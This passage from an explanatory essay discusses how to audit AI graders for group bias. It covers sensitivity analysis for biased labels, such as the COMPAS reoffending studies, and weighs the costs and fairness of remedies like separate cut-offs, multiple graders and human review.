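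All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct. When nobody can measure the error in the reference labels, a sensitivity analysis can show how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for tools that predict reoffending. Its data show who was arrested again, not who committed another offence, and police may catch a larger share of the offenders in one racial group than in another.

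Fogliato and colleagues assumed that some white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, then calculated the range of error rates this would allow. For simplicity, they treated Black defendants' records as correct. The COMPAS scores passed a test of whether each score meant the same risk of arrest for both races, but they would fail the same test for reoffending if just twenty white defendants, all with the same score, had reoffended without being arrested.

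In data from Pennsylvania, a tool that the researchers built appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. It could have passed the audit if about 7% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest. These are extreme cases, because the analysis assumes that the reoffenders who escaped arrest had whatever scores would most worsen the audit result or, in Pennsylvania, most improve it.

The same reasoning applies to an audit with only a pooled validation, such as Kumar and colleagues', in which an AI grader judged three of the seven tasks. The stereotype score was 12 points higher for caste than for race, and 3 points higher for race than for religion. If all seven tasks counted equally, the grader's net errors on those three tasks would have to differ by 28 points between caste and race to explain the whole gap, and by only 7 points between race and religion. A 28-point difference seems unlikely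 for a grader with a kappa of 0.79, but a 7-point difference is quite possible, so the order of race and religion is much less certain.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels for every group | Often thousands of labels per group | Wrong labels on individual texts |
| A separate cut-off for each group | Labels to set each cut-off, and a grader that gives scores | Noise, and possible legal problems |
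| A changed rubric | New validation for every group | Errors that don't come from the instructions |
| Several graders | Several times the computing cost | Errors that the graders share |
| Human review of one group's texts | Staff time for each text | Errors on the other groups |

Human labels for every group are the safest choice for an audit, because they let the auditor make a separate correction for each group. If both groups' replies come from the same prompts, people can label both replies to each prompt. The auditor can then measure directly how far the grader distorts the gap between the groups, as Crayton did for pairs of prompts. But when a method needs more labels from the people a model represents worst, those people do more of the work, and Mehrotra and colleagues argue that their pay should reflect it.

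Separate cut-offs work best when the grader's scores for one group are shifted up or down. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) found signs of such shifts in 117 models that read chest X-rays. In one dataset, the same racial group had both the lowest sensitivity and the lowest false-alarm rate in 60 of the models, about twice as many as expected by chance. A lower cut-off for that group would raise both rates.

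The best cut-off for decisions may be the wrong one for measurement. The grader misses harmful texts about group B at twice the rate it misses those about group A, which calls for a lower cut-off for B. But it already flags 8.8% of the texts about B when only 5% are harmful, and a lower cut-off would raise the flagged share further. An auditor who needs both good decisions and accurate rates should choose the cut-off for its effect on decisions, then correct the measured rates.

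Changing the rubric is the easiest remedy to try, but it can create new errors for another group. In Wang and Song's study, adding a definition caused one grader to miss more abuse of immigrants.

Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. If three graders each miss 20% of the harmful texts about a group independently, a majority vote misses about 10%. If they all miss the same texts, it still misses 20%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing models from different families did not make their errors independent when they shared a prompt. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses three or more imperfect labels per text to correct an analysis without needing human gold labels. This method could save a lot of money, but comparing graders cannot reveal a bias they all have to the same degree.

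Human review of only one group's texts can make a comparison worse. If people checked only the texts about group B that the grader flagged, they would remove the 48 false alarms but not find the 10 misses. The measured rate for B would fall to 4% while A's stayed at 42%, a ratio of 10.5 instead of 8.0. Checking the flagged texts for both groups would give 36% for A and 4% for B, a ratio of 9.0. Reviewers also need to see a sample of unflagged texts from each group.

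### Is it fair to treat the groups differently?

Some of these remedies apply different rules to different groups, and many people would object to that on principle. With separate cut-offs, two posts with the same score can get different labels because of who they are about or who wrote them. Separate cut-offs may also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race, religion, sex or national origin. A company that used an AI grader to score job applicants' written answers could not lawfully correct the grader's errors this way.

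The equal-treatment objection is weak when applied to audit corrections. Using group B's own error rates changes an estimate about thousands of texts, and nobody has a post removed or loses a job because of it. Using pooled rates instead would make the audit less accurate about how the system treats each group.

The objection that separate cut-offs treat groups differently is more serious when the cut-offs decide what happens to people. Defenders can reply that a shared cut-off also treats groups differently if the grader gives equally harmful texts different scores, but the evidence that the texts are equally harmful may come from biased human labels. A cut-off based on a group's average also won't suit every text about that group, and some texts will be assigned to the wrong group. Improving the grader for everyone avoids these problems, so it makes sense to try that first. Separate cut-offs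 are worth considering only where the law allows them and the difference in scores appears against more than one set of human labels.
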